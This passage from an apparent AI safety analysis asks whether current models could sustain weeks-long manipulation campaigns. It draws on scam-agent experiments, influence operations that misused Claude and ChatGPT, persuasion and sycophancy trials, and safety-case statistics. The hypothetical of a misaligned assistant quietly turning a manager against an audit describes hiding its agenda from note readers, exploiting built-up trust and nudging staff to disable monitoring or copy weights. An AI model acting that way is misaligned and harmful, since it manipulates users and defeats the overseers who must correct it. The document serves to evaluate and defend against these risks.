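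If the manager's assistant ran on software like this, it would not need to remember in week four that it had decided in week one to wait for the director's visit, because the decision would be in the agenda entry for that Friday. If its manner had loosened on Thursday, it would begin Friday from the original description of its character. Some of Thursday's manner might still carry over through the summary, as drift survived compaction in the ContextEcho sessions.

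Criminal organisations already run long manipulations this way with human workers. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders from romance-baiting scams, in which a stranger builds trust over weeks of text messages and then steers the victim towards a fake investment. Most were low-level workers, predominantly trafficking survivors. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did the early, conversational work. They followed playbooks, kept to assigned personas and often shared a victim with other operators. Across the interviews, 127 insiders described systematic handovers. Such a campaign can last for months even though few of the people in it keep the whole plan in mind.

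Splitting a campaign into days means a bad day need not ruin the next one, since the software starts each day from the same persona and agenda. But it does not make it more likely that every day goes well. On the constant-rate curve, a model with a one-hour horizon has about a 79% chance of getting through a 20-minute contact and a 0.1% chance of getting through thirty in a row, the same as for one ten-hour task. On average, about 24 of the thirty contacts would go well. Whether that is enough depends on how much the other six damage the campaign.

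### A week of messages with one human and one AI

Gressel and colleagues tested a scaffold of this kind on people. They recruited 36 volunteers, mostly through a university, and used four in a pilot. Ten of the 32 who began the main study withdrew, leaving 22. The volunteers believed they were in a study of how people form relationships online. Each exchanged text messages with two partners for seven days and had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers did not know that one partner was a person and the other was an AI agent.

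Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the agent's side of the conversation, and GPT-4o wrote the daily summaries. Both models are now old, and METR's table lists a time horizon of one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each day the agent started from a backstory, a set of objectives, that day's agenda, a summary of every earlier day and the last 20 messages. One component decided whether the agent should write first after a long silence, and another made its messages look like casual texting.

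The human and AI partners followed the same general agenda, which the researchers had based on scam playbooks and victims' chats but kept platonic. It moved from small talk to more personal subjects. On the fifth day the AI persona mentioned an app in passing, and on the seventh it asked the volunteer to install it. The app was harmless and stood in for a real scam's fake investment platform. Linking two conversations held two days apart takes the kind of coherence a campaign needs, but the researchers had written this link into the agenda in advance.

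After the week, the volunteers trusted the AI significantly more than a human partner overall (p = 0.007). They also trusted it more emotionally and felt more connected to it, and both differences were significant. A lack of coherence should damage reliability most, measured as whether volunteers expected the partner to keep promises and commitments. The AI scored higher there too, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.076).

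The AI also got 46% of the volunteers (about ten of 22) to install the app, against 18% (about four) for the human partners. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant, but they give p-values only for the trust scales. An exact test that treats the answers as two separate groups gives a p-value of about 0.10, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. A paired test would be more suitable because each volunteer dealt with both partners. Its p-value could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.18, depending on how many people complied with both. The result suggests that the AI was at least as persuasive as the human partners, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

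Factors other than skill could explain the AI's lead. Volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, which answered within minutes and kept showing interest, while the human partners were university staff doing this as part of their jobs. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle app and a productivity app, under different pretexts. Both introduced themselves as part of the study team, which probably made the request seem safer. That could have raised both figures but wouldn't explain the difference between them.

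The agent made the kinds of mistakes to be expected from the experiments on memory. It forgot a participant's name and introduced itself again to someone it already knew. Apologizing for being forgetful was enough to smooth this over. Some volunteers briefly suspected that they were talking to an AI, usually because their partner seemed to know too much, but nearly all of them decided it was human. One asked directly and believed the agent's answer about typing between work projects.

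After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, since people reinterpret small oddities once they know what to look for. The volunteers may also have partly noticed the oddities during the week but seen no reason to act on them. In either case, the oddities were detectable but did not stop the agent.

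Gressel and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. The sample was small and probably more used to digital technology than a scammer's typical targets. The volunteers had agreed to talk every day, so we can't tell from the study whether an AI would hold the attention of someone free to stop replying. Ten withdrew, citing reasons such as lack of time, and would count as failures in a real campaign. Installing a harmless app is a smaller step than handing over savings. The human partners had six hours of training, without the months of practice and the coercion that drive real scam workers, so real scammers might have narrowed the gap.

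The study's main limitation as evidence on the inability argument is its length. Gressel and colleagues note that seven days is too short to show whether a model can keep up a persona over the months that real scams take. Volunteers had to talk with each partner for at least 105 minutes in total, compared with ten hours in the manager's case. Even so, if failures come at a constant rate, a model with a one-hour time horizon would have only about a 30% chance of getting through 105 minutes without one. The agent made small mistakes but still did better than people on the final request, so the volunteers were more tolerant of errors than a software test would be.

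### How much forgiveness a campaign needs

Suppose that in each contact the assistant has a 5% chance of a serious slip, one bad enough to end the campaign if the manager takes it badly. The chance of thirty contacts without a slip is

0.95^30 ≈ 0.21

so about four campaigns in five would contain at least one. Now suppose she forgives four slips in five. Only the fifth ends the campaign, which lowers the chance of a fatal slip to 1% per contact, and the campaign survives with probability

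0.99^30 ≈ 0.74

In general, if p is the chance of a slip per contact, r the share that the target forgives and n the number of contacts, then

chance of survival = (1 − p × (1 − r))^n

The table gives the result for thirty contacts.

| Chance of a serious slip per contact | None forgiven | Half forgiven | Four in five forgiven | Nine in ten forgiven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 86% | 94% | 97% |
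| 5% | 21% | 47% | 74% | 86% |
| 10% | 4% | 21% | 55% | 74% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 4% | 29% | 55% |

If four in five of a model's slips are forgiven, its campaign is as likely to survive as if it had made one-fifth as many. An evaluation that treats every slip as fatal can therefore badly underestimate how many campaigns survive. With a 10% slip rate, it would predict that 4% survive, when the true figure could be above half.

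The formula assumes that the manager forgives the fifth slip as readily as the first, which is doubtful because people add up their suspicions. But a campaign with a 5% slip rate averages only 1.5 slips in thirty contacts, so it can often survive even if her patience is limited. It survives about 55% of the time if she ends contact at the second slip, and about 81% of the time if she ends it at the third.

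Nobody has measured how often people forgive an agent's mistakes. Gressel and colleagues describe the mistakes and how easily the agent recovered, but they give no counts. Their volunteers had also promised to keep talking for a week, so stopping after an odd message would have meant leaving the study.

The kind of slip matters too. The agent had to pass as human, so forgetting a name could have exposed it. The manager knows she is talking to an AI and probably expects it to forget things. She would be less forgiving of a slip that revealed an interest in the audit, so a safety case that relies on slips would have to count that kind separately.

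### Forty-six days in the role of the target

The longest conversations in this literature come from CHATTERBOX, a system that poses as a potential victim and talks to real scammers to learn how they work (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025, *Victim as a Service*). The researchers gave it 37 invented personas with accounts on Truth Social and Bluesky, and let scammers make the first contact.

CHATTERBOX ran for 49 days in July and August 2025. It received messages from 4,725 scammer accounts and talked to 568 of them. Conversations of at least ten turns averaged 44 messages over 7.8 days. The longest lasted 46.3 days, nearly the whole deployment, so a longer run might well have produced longer conversations. The open-weight models DeepSeek-V3 and, later, Kimi-K2-Instruct wrote the replies.

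The scaffold again supplied what the models lacked. Each persona had a fixed biography that stayed in the model's context throughout. In early trials, the model lost track of time, saying good morning in the evening or ignoring a gap of several days. It handled time better after the researchers added the date, time and platform to every message. METR's horizons leave out gaps between sessions, and in this setting timestamps did much to remove that obstacle.

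People supervised the system closely. A researcher approved each new conversation and chose its opening line from a short list, and a person had to approve the first ten exchanges. After that, the model could reply on its own, but the software required a human check after every ten messages from the scammer, or earlier if the scammer wanted a photograph or a move to another platform. Reviewers could choose among several drafts, edit one or write their own reply. An average conversation contained about 30 messages from the scammer, so a person would have checked it about twice more after the first ten exchanges.

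Spokoyny and colleagues do not report how many replies people edited or replaced, so the figure of 46 days describes the model and its reviewers together. It is weaker evidence about the model alone than the week in Gressel's study, in which staff read the chats for signs of distress but the agent wrote its own messages.

CHATTERBOX also had an easier job than a manipulator, because it could stay in a conversation for weeks without steering it towards a goal. For ethical reasons it never tried to restart a conversation that the scammer had dropped, and the scammers sent about two-thirds of the messages. They decided when to talk, which subjects to raise and when to bring up money. They also had a financial reason to keep going and to overlook oddities, although many tested whether their target was real.

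The system did show that it could maintain the same invented person for weeks, across breaks, changes of platform and questions designed to expose fakes. The manager's assistant would need that ability, among others, but the result is little evidence of whether the assistant would pick the right week to mention the audit, or change its approach after she rejected an argument.

The victim did have an aim of its own, which was to get scammers to reveal their payment details and other traces of their methods. Its standing instructions included rules for doing this, which the model applied whenever money or a change of platform came up. Such traces appeared in 16.9% of all conversations and in 36.9% of those that moved to WhatsApp, though scammers volunteered some of them. The assistant would similarly wait for an opening and then apply a rule. The manager starts the conversations herself, as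 the scammers did, so the assistant needs no scheduler. It only needs to recognise when the audit is relevant and steer its answers in the same direction each time.

### Influence operations with managed personas

Outside experiments, the best-documented use of models to keep up personas over time is in political influence operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook. Claude decided whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post, and wrote comments to match the account's political leaning. The software kept an updated record of each persona's attributes and past activity, according to Candid.Technology. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users. None of the content went viral, but the operator was aiming for sustained engagement.

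The operator invented the personas, and paying clients in several countries supplied the political aims. Claude's decisions were tactical ones about individual posts.

By 2026, operators relied more on files. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, reports that operators reused written doctrine almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. In one operation, which Anthropic linked to United Arab Emirates government officials, a master file gave Claude the same mission each time, to help dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood. Supplying the goal again at the start of each conversation removes the risk that the model will lose it in between.

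The case closest to the manager's involved real people. An operation that Anthropic linked to an Iranian opposition group cloned an activist's Telegram account and had Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style. Claude then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators ran Claude on a shared agent platform with long-term memory files, and the agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session. The operators wrote and updated the standing instructions in those files, and a committee approved the output.

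Anthropic does not report whether any of these contacts changed their minds, or how long each exchange lasted. It found that most of the influence content drew little or no genuine engagement. These cases are good evidence that a model with the right files can keep up many roles for a long time, but they give little reason to think that doing so persuades anyone.

OpenAI's reports describe a similar division of labour. In the *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), operators who posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants used ChatGPT to write posts and code for managing their accounts, and to polish their work reports. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different AI models at different points in their work. When they do, no single model is present throughout, so the people and their files must provide the continuity.

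ChatGPT also declined to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). This is reassuring about misuse, but it has no bearing on the inability argument. A model that refuses to write a plan may still be able to write one, and a misaligned model would not refuse to pursue its own goal.

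### Whether it matters that humans wrote the plan

People set the aim in every one of these cases and usually wrote the plan as well. Gressel and colleagues wrote the week's agenda, the CHATTERBOX team wrote the victim's rules, and clients or officials supplied the political aims. A defender of the inability argument could therefore argue that the evidence concerns only misuse, and that a misaligned model that had to do everything itself might still fail.

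The point about the aim is correct, but threat reports could hardly show anything else. Companies compile them by looking for customers who break the rules, so every case starts with a human operator, and a model pursuing its own goal would not turn up. Criminals' habits are also weak evidence of what models can do. Gressel's insiders knew of no scam in which AI ran the whole trust-building stage, and they named cost as the main barrier, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model. They also said the final stage, extracting the money, needed improvisation they would not risk delegating.

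The point about the plan is weaker, because writing a plan is a short task. The agenda in Gressel's study consists of a theme for each of seven days and one request prepared two days ahead. Someone who knew the target could probably draft that in an hour or two, and current models can easily handle tasks of that length. Poor coherence over weeks would make it hard for a model to follow such a plan, but wouldn't stop it from writing one.

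Some evidence suggests that models can write plans like this. *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (2025), a pilot study, had a model act as a PhD supervisor and propose steps to build a student's trust and encourage them to enter a PhD programme. Nobody carried out the steps, so the study does not show whether they would have worked. Anthropic reports that in the 2026 cases, three Iranian state-aligned accounts used Claude to produce campaign plans, operating manuals and whole systems of personas, which would otherwise have taken a staffed office to produce. The institutions behind the accounts set the aims, but the model did much of the written planning. Anthropic does not say how good the plans were.

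Models can also follow standing instructions for a long time without much supervision. In a cyber-espionage case from the same report, AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's tools and reworked the tools until they went undetected. The human operators stepped in mainly to refine the written workflows. However, the agents got clear feedback after each attempt, which the manager's assistant would not get.

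The evidence is mixed on the harder question of whether a model will write its own notes, return to them days later and act on them with no person involved. Most of it comes from settings without a human target. Shapira and colleagues' agents hardly used the file meant for their next steps, and the models in Lifelong-Sotopia made poor use of their own summaries when a scene depended on them. Claude Opus 4.6 did better in the vending-machine simulation, where Andon Labs gave it a goal but no plan.

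In Gressel's study, the models kept their own memory by writing summaries that carried each day into the next, but the researchers kept the plan. They fixed the week's outline before any volunteer sent a message, and the request on the seventh day did not depend on what the volunteer had said on the third. The study therefore doesn't show whether the agent could have revised the plan. A fixed outline is acceptable for a week of friendly chat with someone who has agreed to take part. Over six weeks, the manager would probably raise an objection that the original plan had not allowed for, and the assistant would have to rewrite the remaining weeks around it.

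The company has already supplied most of the scaffold for legitimate reasons. Its memory feature stores notes between conversations, its standing description of the assistant serves as a persona, and the manager opens a new chat whenever she has work to do. Only the agenda is missing, and the assistant could write that itself, though unlike a scammer it would have to hide the agenda from anyone who reads its notes.

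Researchers could test how much this missing part matters by repeating Gressel's week-long study with two groups of volunteers, one on an agenda written by researchers and the other on an agenda that the model wrote and could revise. If the model's agenda did as well as the researchers', the fact that humans wrote the earlier plans would no longer support the inability argument. If it did much worse, developers would have their first direct evidence that current models can't run a campaign without a human planner.

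## Influence that builds up from a stable disposition without any plan

An assistant with no agenda could still influence someone over weeks if it has a disposition, meaning a tendency that shows up in the same direction in every conversation. Suppose its training left it slightly inclined to see audits as a waste of time. Whenever the manager mentions her audit, it dwells a little longer on the drawbacks than on the benefits. It remembers nothing between conversations and isn't trying to get the audit cancelled. But if every conversation leaves her slightly less supportive of the audit, she could be much less supportive after six weeks.

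If influence can build up this way, the first premise of the inability argument does not hold for it, because only the model's parameters have to stay the same. Persona drift might weaken the disposition late in a long conversation, but the next conversation would start from the same trained model.

### Thirty small shifts

Put the manager's support for the audit on a scale from 0 to 100, and suppose each contact lowers it by half a point. Thirty contacts lower it by

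30 × 0.5 = 15 points

Now suppose each contact moves her half a point in a random direction. Most of the shifts cancel out, and her typical distance from where she started is

0.5 × √30 ≈ 2.7 points

She ends up less than 3 points from her starting position about 64% of the time.

The assistant doesn't have to lean the same way in every contact. If it pushes against the audit in three contacts out of four and for it in the fourth, the total shift still averages 7.5 points. The total from a lean grows in proportion to the number of contacts, whereas the typical total from random shifts grows only with the square root of that number. The bias and variance that Hägele and colleagues measured in models' errors differ in the same way.

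Half a point is an assumption, but a modest one. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, people's views moved by about 13 points after a median of 14 minutes with a model that was trying to persuade them, and half a point is about 4% of that. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports that voice conversations with models changed people's views even without any explicit instruction to persuade, and that the size and direction of the change varied with the stance. Nobody has measured how a passing remark from a work assistant affects people's views.

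### How long each shift lasts

The 15-point total assumes that the shift from the first contact lasts in full until the thirtieth. Most measured shifts fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. In the study of expert persuaders, about 15% of the effect remained after a median of ten months, in a follow-up that the researchers had not preregistered.

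Other shifts lasted better, but over shorter periods. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) found the same effect 14 days after the conversation as immediately after it. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) followed up with only 47 people, 14 to 16 days later. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), an AI tutor was initially better than a textbook at correcting false beliefs. Its lead had shrunk after two months, but both groups still did better than people who had received neither.

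To see what fading does to the total, let s be the size of each shift, n the number of contacts, and r the share of a shift that survives from one contact to the next. Then

total = s × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

The table applies this to thirty half-point shifts spread evenly over six weeks, on the assumption that each shift loses a fixed share of its remaining size every day.

| How much of a shift survives | Thirty shifts in one direction | Thirty shifts in random directions (typical size) |
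|---|---|---|
| All of it | 15 points | 2.7 points |
| 15% after ten months | 13.2 points | 2.4 points |
| 40% after a month | 8.6 points | 1.7 points |
| 50% after a week | 3.8 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% after a day | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |

At the one-month rate, the manager would lose 8.6 points of support, a little over half of the simple sum. If the relationship went on for years, the total would level off at about 12 points, because new shifts would only replace the ones that had faded.

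Shifts probably don't fade at a constant rate, though. If 60% of a shift disappeared every month, almost nothing would be left after ten months, yet the follow-up found 15% left. The studies used different models and issues, but together they suggest that shifts fade quickly at first and slowly afterwards. If each shift fell to 40% within a few days and then stayed there, the total would be about 6 points.

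All of these figures come from adding up the effects of single conversations. The persuasion researchers say it is an open question whether repeated conversations sustain or compound those effects. The four weekly sessions of *Talk2AI* could help answer it, but its 770 participants were the people who completed every session, out of 2,644 who registered, and anyone the chatbot annoyed may have dropped out.

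### Saturation and resistance

Later shifts may also be smaller than earlier ones. In the study of expert persuaders, persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of checkable claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation, three times as many as a version limited to human speed and length, but was only 4.2 points more persuasive. The study compared separate conversations, so it doesn't show what happens when the same person hears the same case again. Still, an assistant without memory would probably repeat its few arguments against audits, and the manager would have heard them all within a week or two.

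She may also have only a short distance to move. Suppose the assistant is lukewarm about audits, and her opinion can't fall below its own, which is 10 points under hers. If each contact closes 5% of the remaining gap, the first moves her half a point and the thirtieth about a tenth of a point, for a total of

10 × (1 − 0.95^30) ≈ 7.9 points

Resistance could reverse the effect. If the manager notices the lean after ten contacts and reacts against it by half a point each time, she finishes 5 points more supportive of the audit than she began. She is responsible for the audit and probably has firm views about it. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) says that a few interactions are unlikely to change someone's mind on a question where they have strong priors, and suggests that evaluators may need to study many interactions over long periods.

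### What changed over weeks of chatbot use

No published trial seems to have exposed people for weeks to a chatbot with a slight lean on one issue. But several have had people use a chatbot for about a month and measured how they felt about the chatbot and about other people.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that asked 981 people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine conditions, which combined three formats (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or free choice). On average, people became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Every group used the chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

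Participants who used the chatbot more ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. They chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to the heavier use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the trial, a quarter of the manager's ten hours.

In a trial by the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, 2,028 UK adults talked to a version of Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). The researchers adjusted the model's activations to produce five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the model could read earlier chats. In a parallel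 trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the final questions a month later.

Effects in the month-long trial moved in different directions:

- **Appeal faded.** People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more in the twentieth.
- **Attachment grew.** Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warm ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot.
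- **The sense of being understood declined,** by 1.7 points a week.
- **Seeing the AI as a friend levelled off.** Warm versions moved people about 14 points from "tool" towards "friend". The change appeared within the first week and then stayed the same.
- **Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.**

The result closest to the additive model is about the belief that AI is conscious. After a month, people who had talked to the warm versions scored 4.9 points higher on this belief than people who had talked to the cold versions. After a single conversation, the difference was 0.9 points, which is not distinguishable from zero. If the belief grew evenly over twenty sessions, each session added about a quarter of a point, half of what the example assumes for the manager. Kirk and colleagues measured it only at the end, so it may have grown in some other way. The warm versions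 also claimed to have feelings and experiences, which is a stronger influence than a slight preference about audits.

Access to earlier chats made little difference to most outcomes, although people clearly noticed when the model had it. If a lean influenced people only through remembered details, its effect would have been weaker without them.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of a chatbot's tendency to agree, with 1,364 US adults. Three groups had twelve conversations about personal problems with a GPT-4o model, which affirmed their views (the sycophantic version), stayed neutral or challenged them, depending on the group. A fourth group had no chatbot. The researchers reset the chat history after every conversation.

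People felt increasingly understood by both the sycophantic and neutral chatbots, but ratings of the sycophantic one started higher and rose faster. Mood and certainty stayed flat or declined slightly. The sycophantic group also became nearly as willing to ask the AI for personal advice as to ask friends and family. Its difference from the neutral group was small (0.37 points on a seven-point scale), but appeared early and persisted. At the end, the sycophantic group was slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), but spent no less time with others.

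Relying on AI can also affect judgement. In the study *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged more accurately whether information was true while an AI helped them, but their accuracy on new items without help fell over four weeks.

Longer use is harder to study. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, but the study did not assign people to use the product, and 108 of the 439 had given up chatbots altogether. The direction of the effect can also differ by product, since *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a six-week study in which a wellness companion improved college students' well-being.

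These trials partly support the additive model. Some effects of a constant manner accumulated without a plan, but many levelled off early or faded. Most of the effects that grew were on the person's relationship with the AI, not on her opinion about a separate question such as an audit.

### How training can create a lean

Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their replies, so the chatbots learn to give more of the kinds of reply that people rate highly. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) traces chatbots' agreeableness to this method. The ratings usually apply to single replies or short exchanges. If people slightly prefer agreement, training makes the model agree more in all its conversations, even if it has no goal of doing so.

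People seem to prefer sycophantic chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, then choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Because models lean towards agreement by default, the researchers had to add a second step to remove leftover validation from the neutral chatbot's replies.

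Kirk and colleagues also found that models released between 2023 and 2025 became steadily more relationship-seeking, by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. They suggest that training on short-term preferences may explain why current models are so social and sycophantic. Because the appeal of warmth faded over their month-long study, short-term preferences would overstate how much people like it in the long run.

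Training on feedback can produce a more selective disposition. Dassanayake and colleagues describe experiments by Williams and co-authors, first published in 2024, in which models optimised for user feedback learned to manipulate vulnerable users, giving them harmful encouragement to earn good ratings while behaving appropriately with everyone else. The models are old, but the mechanism does not depend on memory. A model only has to recognise signs of vulnerability in the current conversation, and the same person will probably show them again next time. To an observer, this would look like a campaign against particular people, even though no instance of the model had selected them as targets.

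Sycophancy would not necessarily turn the manager against the audit, because a sycophantic assistant agrees with her whether she complains about the audit or defends it. A consistent bias against audits would have to come from something else in training, such as raters who liked being told that a tedious task could wait. That is a guess, and nobody has reported such a bias.

### When a lean follows the user

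A sycophantic chatbot's influence can grow over time because it agrees with what the user already believes. A user mentions a suspicion, the chatbot supports it, and the user returns more confident, with a stronger claim for the chatbot to agree with. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models this loop with simulated users who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes but don't know that the chatbot is sycophantic. Even these users became confident in false beliefs more often with a sycophantic chatbot than with an impartial one.

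*AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, March 2026) looked for the same pattern in simulated conversations with actual language models. An AI model played Reddit users, using samples of their posts. One group of 1,166 users had posted often in communities about experiences such as paranoia and hallucinations, while a matched comparison group had posted only about ordinary subjects such as cooking. The simulated users talked to GPT-5, Llama-8B and Qwen-8B for 34 turns, and a classifier scored each turn from 0 to 1 for delusion-related language.

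In the vulnerable group, the score rose by about 0.02 per turn with all three models, while in the comparison group it fell slightly. When the model received the user's current score before each reply, the vulnerable group's score instead fell by between 0.017 and 0.019 per turn.

The increase must have slowed at some point, as expected if scores were saturating. The vulnerable group averaged 0.75 with GPT-5, and a straight line with that average and a slope of 0.021 would end at about 1.1, above the maximum score.

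The simulation is weak evidence about people. An AI model wrote the users' side, and two models may encourage each other in ways that a person would not. The score measures language, not belief, and Shimgekar and colleagues make no clinical claims. Each conversation was continuous, so the study doesn't show whether the effect would last until the next day's chat. The study does give a reason to expect a lean to have the most influence on people who already share it. A manager who privately resents the audit would be at more risk than one who believes in it.

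### What a disposition lacks

An assistant with only a stable disposition isn't trying to get the audit cancelled, so it won't suggest cancelling it on the day when the manager is most likely to agree. A change in her opinion may also not be enough to make her cancel it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations changed both attitudes and behaviour, but that the two effects were uncorrelated. How much people felt they had learned predicted the change in their attitudes (r = 0.85) but not in their behaviour (r = −0.16). The manager might rate the audit 8.6 points lower and still carry it out because it is her job.

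This kind of influence also doesn't adapt to setbacks. If the manager shows that the audit will pay for itself, an assistant with a lean but no plan would still bring up the cost the following week.

A stable lean also produces the same pattern for everyone who tests for it. An auditor could ask the assistant about audits in a thousand fresh conversations and count how often it argued against them. A rate of 60% instead of 50% would be a difference of about six standard errors. A scheming model might behave well whenever it suspected a test, but a simple lean involves no such concealment.

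A lean is harder to catch than this suggests. A selective lean, like the one in the Williams experiments, shows up only with people who have certain traits, so an auditor who wrote like a confident professional could miss it. Evaluators who looked for the effect in people instead of in the model's replies would also need a very large trial. If the change in opinion over one conversation varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 points, the trial would need about 14,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point shift.

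### Outcomes that need one act and outcomes that need a general shift

Some of the worst outcomes require one person to do one specific thing. Dassanayake and colleagues discuss employees who copy a model's weights to an outside server, raise its access privileges or switch off monitoring. An AI's stable disposition is poorly suited to causing such actions, because even an engineer who feels very warmly towards AI won't copy files to a server unless something prompts her to.

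Other outcomes don't depend on a specific person taking a specific action. The same researchers describe a company where staff gradually come to see safety precautions as obstacles to progress, or where research moves away from promising safety work. They present this as a misaligned model's strategy over many interactions. But a model that merely tended to describe precautions as slow and costly could push in the same direction in thousands of conversations a day. The researchers also point out that technical vulnerabilities can be patched, while changes in the values of the people responsible for risk are much harder to reverse.

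Of these general shifts, growing trust in the AI is the one the trials provide the most evidence for. Staff who see their assistant as a friend, and who have become worse at judging information without it, may check its work less carefully, which weakens oversight even if nobody decides to weaken it.

A general shift in opinion can also produce specific acts if it reaches enough people. Suppose a thousand managers are each responsible for an audit, their support for it averages 70 with a standard deviation of 15, and a manager cancels when her support falls below 30. About 4 would cancel anyway. If the assistant's lean lowers everyone's support by 8.6 points, about 18 would. The assistant could not have chosen which managers cancelled, but that would matter little to a company that needs every audit to happen. The calculation assumes that acts follow opinions, which the evidence on political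 action makes doubtful.

A model can also exploit trust that was built in earlier conversations. Six weeks of consistent, agreeable help could lead the manager to trust the assistant, without the assistant having planned it. In the thirtieth conversation, a misaligned model would then need to make only one well-judged request to someone already inclined to say yes. It would have to stay coherent for twenty minutes, and even without memory it could tell from the way she wrote that she trusted it.

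## What an inability claim based on coherence would have to show

The claim that current AI cannot sustain a long manipulation campaign is too vague to test. To use it in a safety case, a developer would have to specify how long the campaign lasts, how many people the model can try it on, how often the model may succeed and what help it has. For the manager's company, a testable version might be that an assistant with memory and scaffolding, over six weeks and ten hours of conversation, gets fewer than one manager in a thousand to cancel an audit she would otherwise have kept.

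The test would also have to include shorter contact. If the assistant could get the audit cancelled in a single 20-minute conversation, it would not need a campaign, and its coherence would not matter. Evaluators would therefore need separate groups of managers who have one conversation, perhaps ten, and all thirty. The claim holds only if success is rare in every group. If success rises with the number of conversations, influence is carrying over between them, regardless of the model's measured horizon.

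### How rare success has to be

Dassanayake and colleagues suggest, as an example, that a developer should have 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task in a set of manipulation tests. The confidence requirement determines how many people the test needs. If nobody gives way in n attempts, the highest success rate p that is still compatible with the result at 99% confidence satisfies

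(1 − p)^n = 0.01

Showing with 99% confidence that the success rate is below 0.001 would take about 4,600 participants if none of the attempts succeeded, or about 6,600 if one did. At ten hours each, 4,600 participants would spend 46,000 hours talking to the assistant to test one task.

Even that assumes that no manager would cancel her audit without the assistant's influence. If 1% would, evaluators would have to compare managers who had the manipulative assistant with managers who had an ordinary one. To show with 99% confidence that the manipulation raised the cancellation rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, they would need about 107,000 managers in each group, even if both groups canceled at the same rate. A developer could reduce the number by choosing an act that almost nobody would do unprompted, but that act might also be harder to bring about than the one that matters.

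A success rate of 0.1% is also less reassuring than it sounds. If the assistant tries the same thing on a thousand managers, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

or 63%. The table shows how this chance depends on the number of people.

| Success rate per person | 100 people | 1,000 people | 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
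| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Whether one successful manipulation is a disaster depends on what it gets someone to do. A company can survive one cancelled audit, but perhaps not one engineer who copies a model's weights to an outside server. Dassanayake and colleagues give one in a million per year as an example of an acceptable probability for that outcome. To stay within that limit, a model that made a thousand attempts a year could have only about a one-in-a-billion chance of succeeding on each, assuming any success led to the theft. No trial with human participants could show that the chance is so low, so a developer would also need evidence that its safeguards work.

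The attempts might not be independent. A thousand copies of one assistant would probably use similar approaches, so they could all fail or many could succeed together. This lowers the chance of at least one success but doesn't change the expected number. Detecting one attempt can also stop the rest. Suppose each campaign has a 0.1% chance of success and a 1% chance that the manager notices and reports it, and the company switches the assistant off everywhere after one report. If the campaigns ran one after another, a success would come before the first report only about 9% of the time. This protection depends on people noticing and the company responding, so it supports an argument about control rather than inability.

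### Which people and which subjects

A success rate measured on one group may not apply to another. The March 2026 studies by Akbulut and colleagues show how much results can differ, even for one model in conversations of similar length. Some participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, while others, for comparison, read cards that argued for one side.

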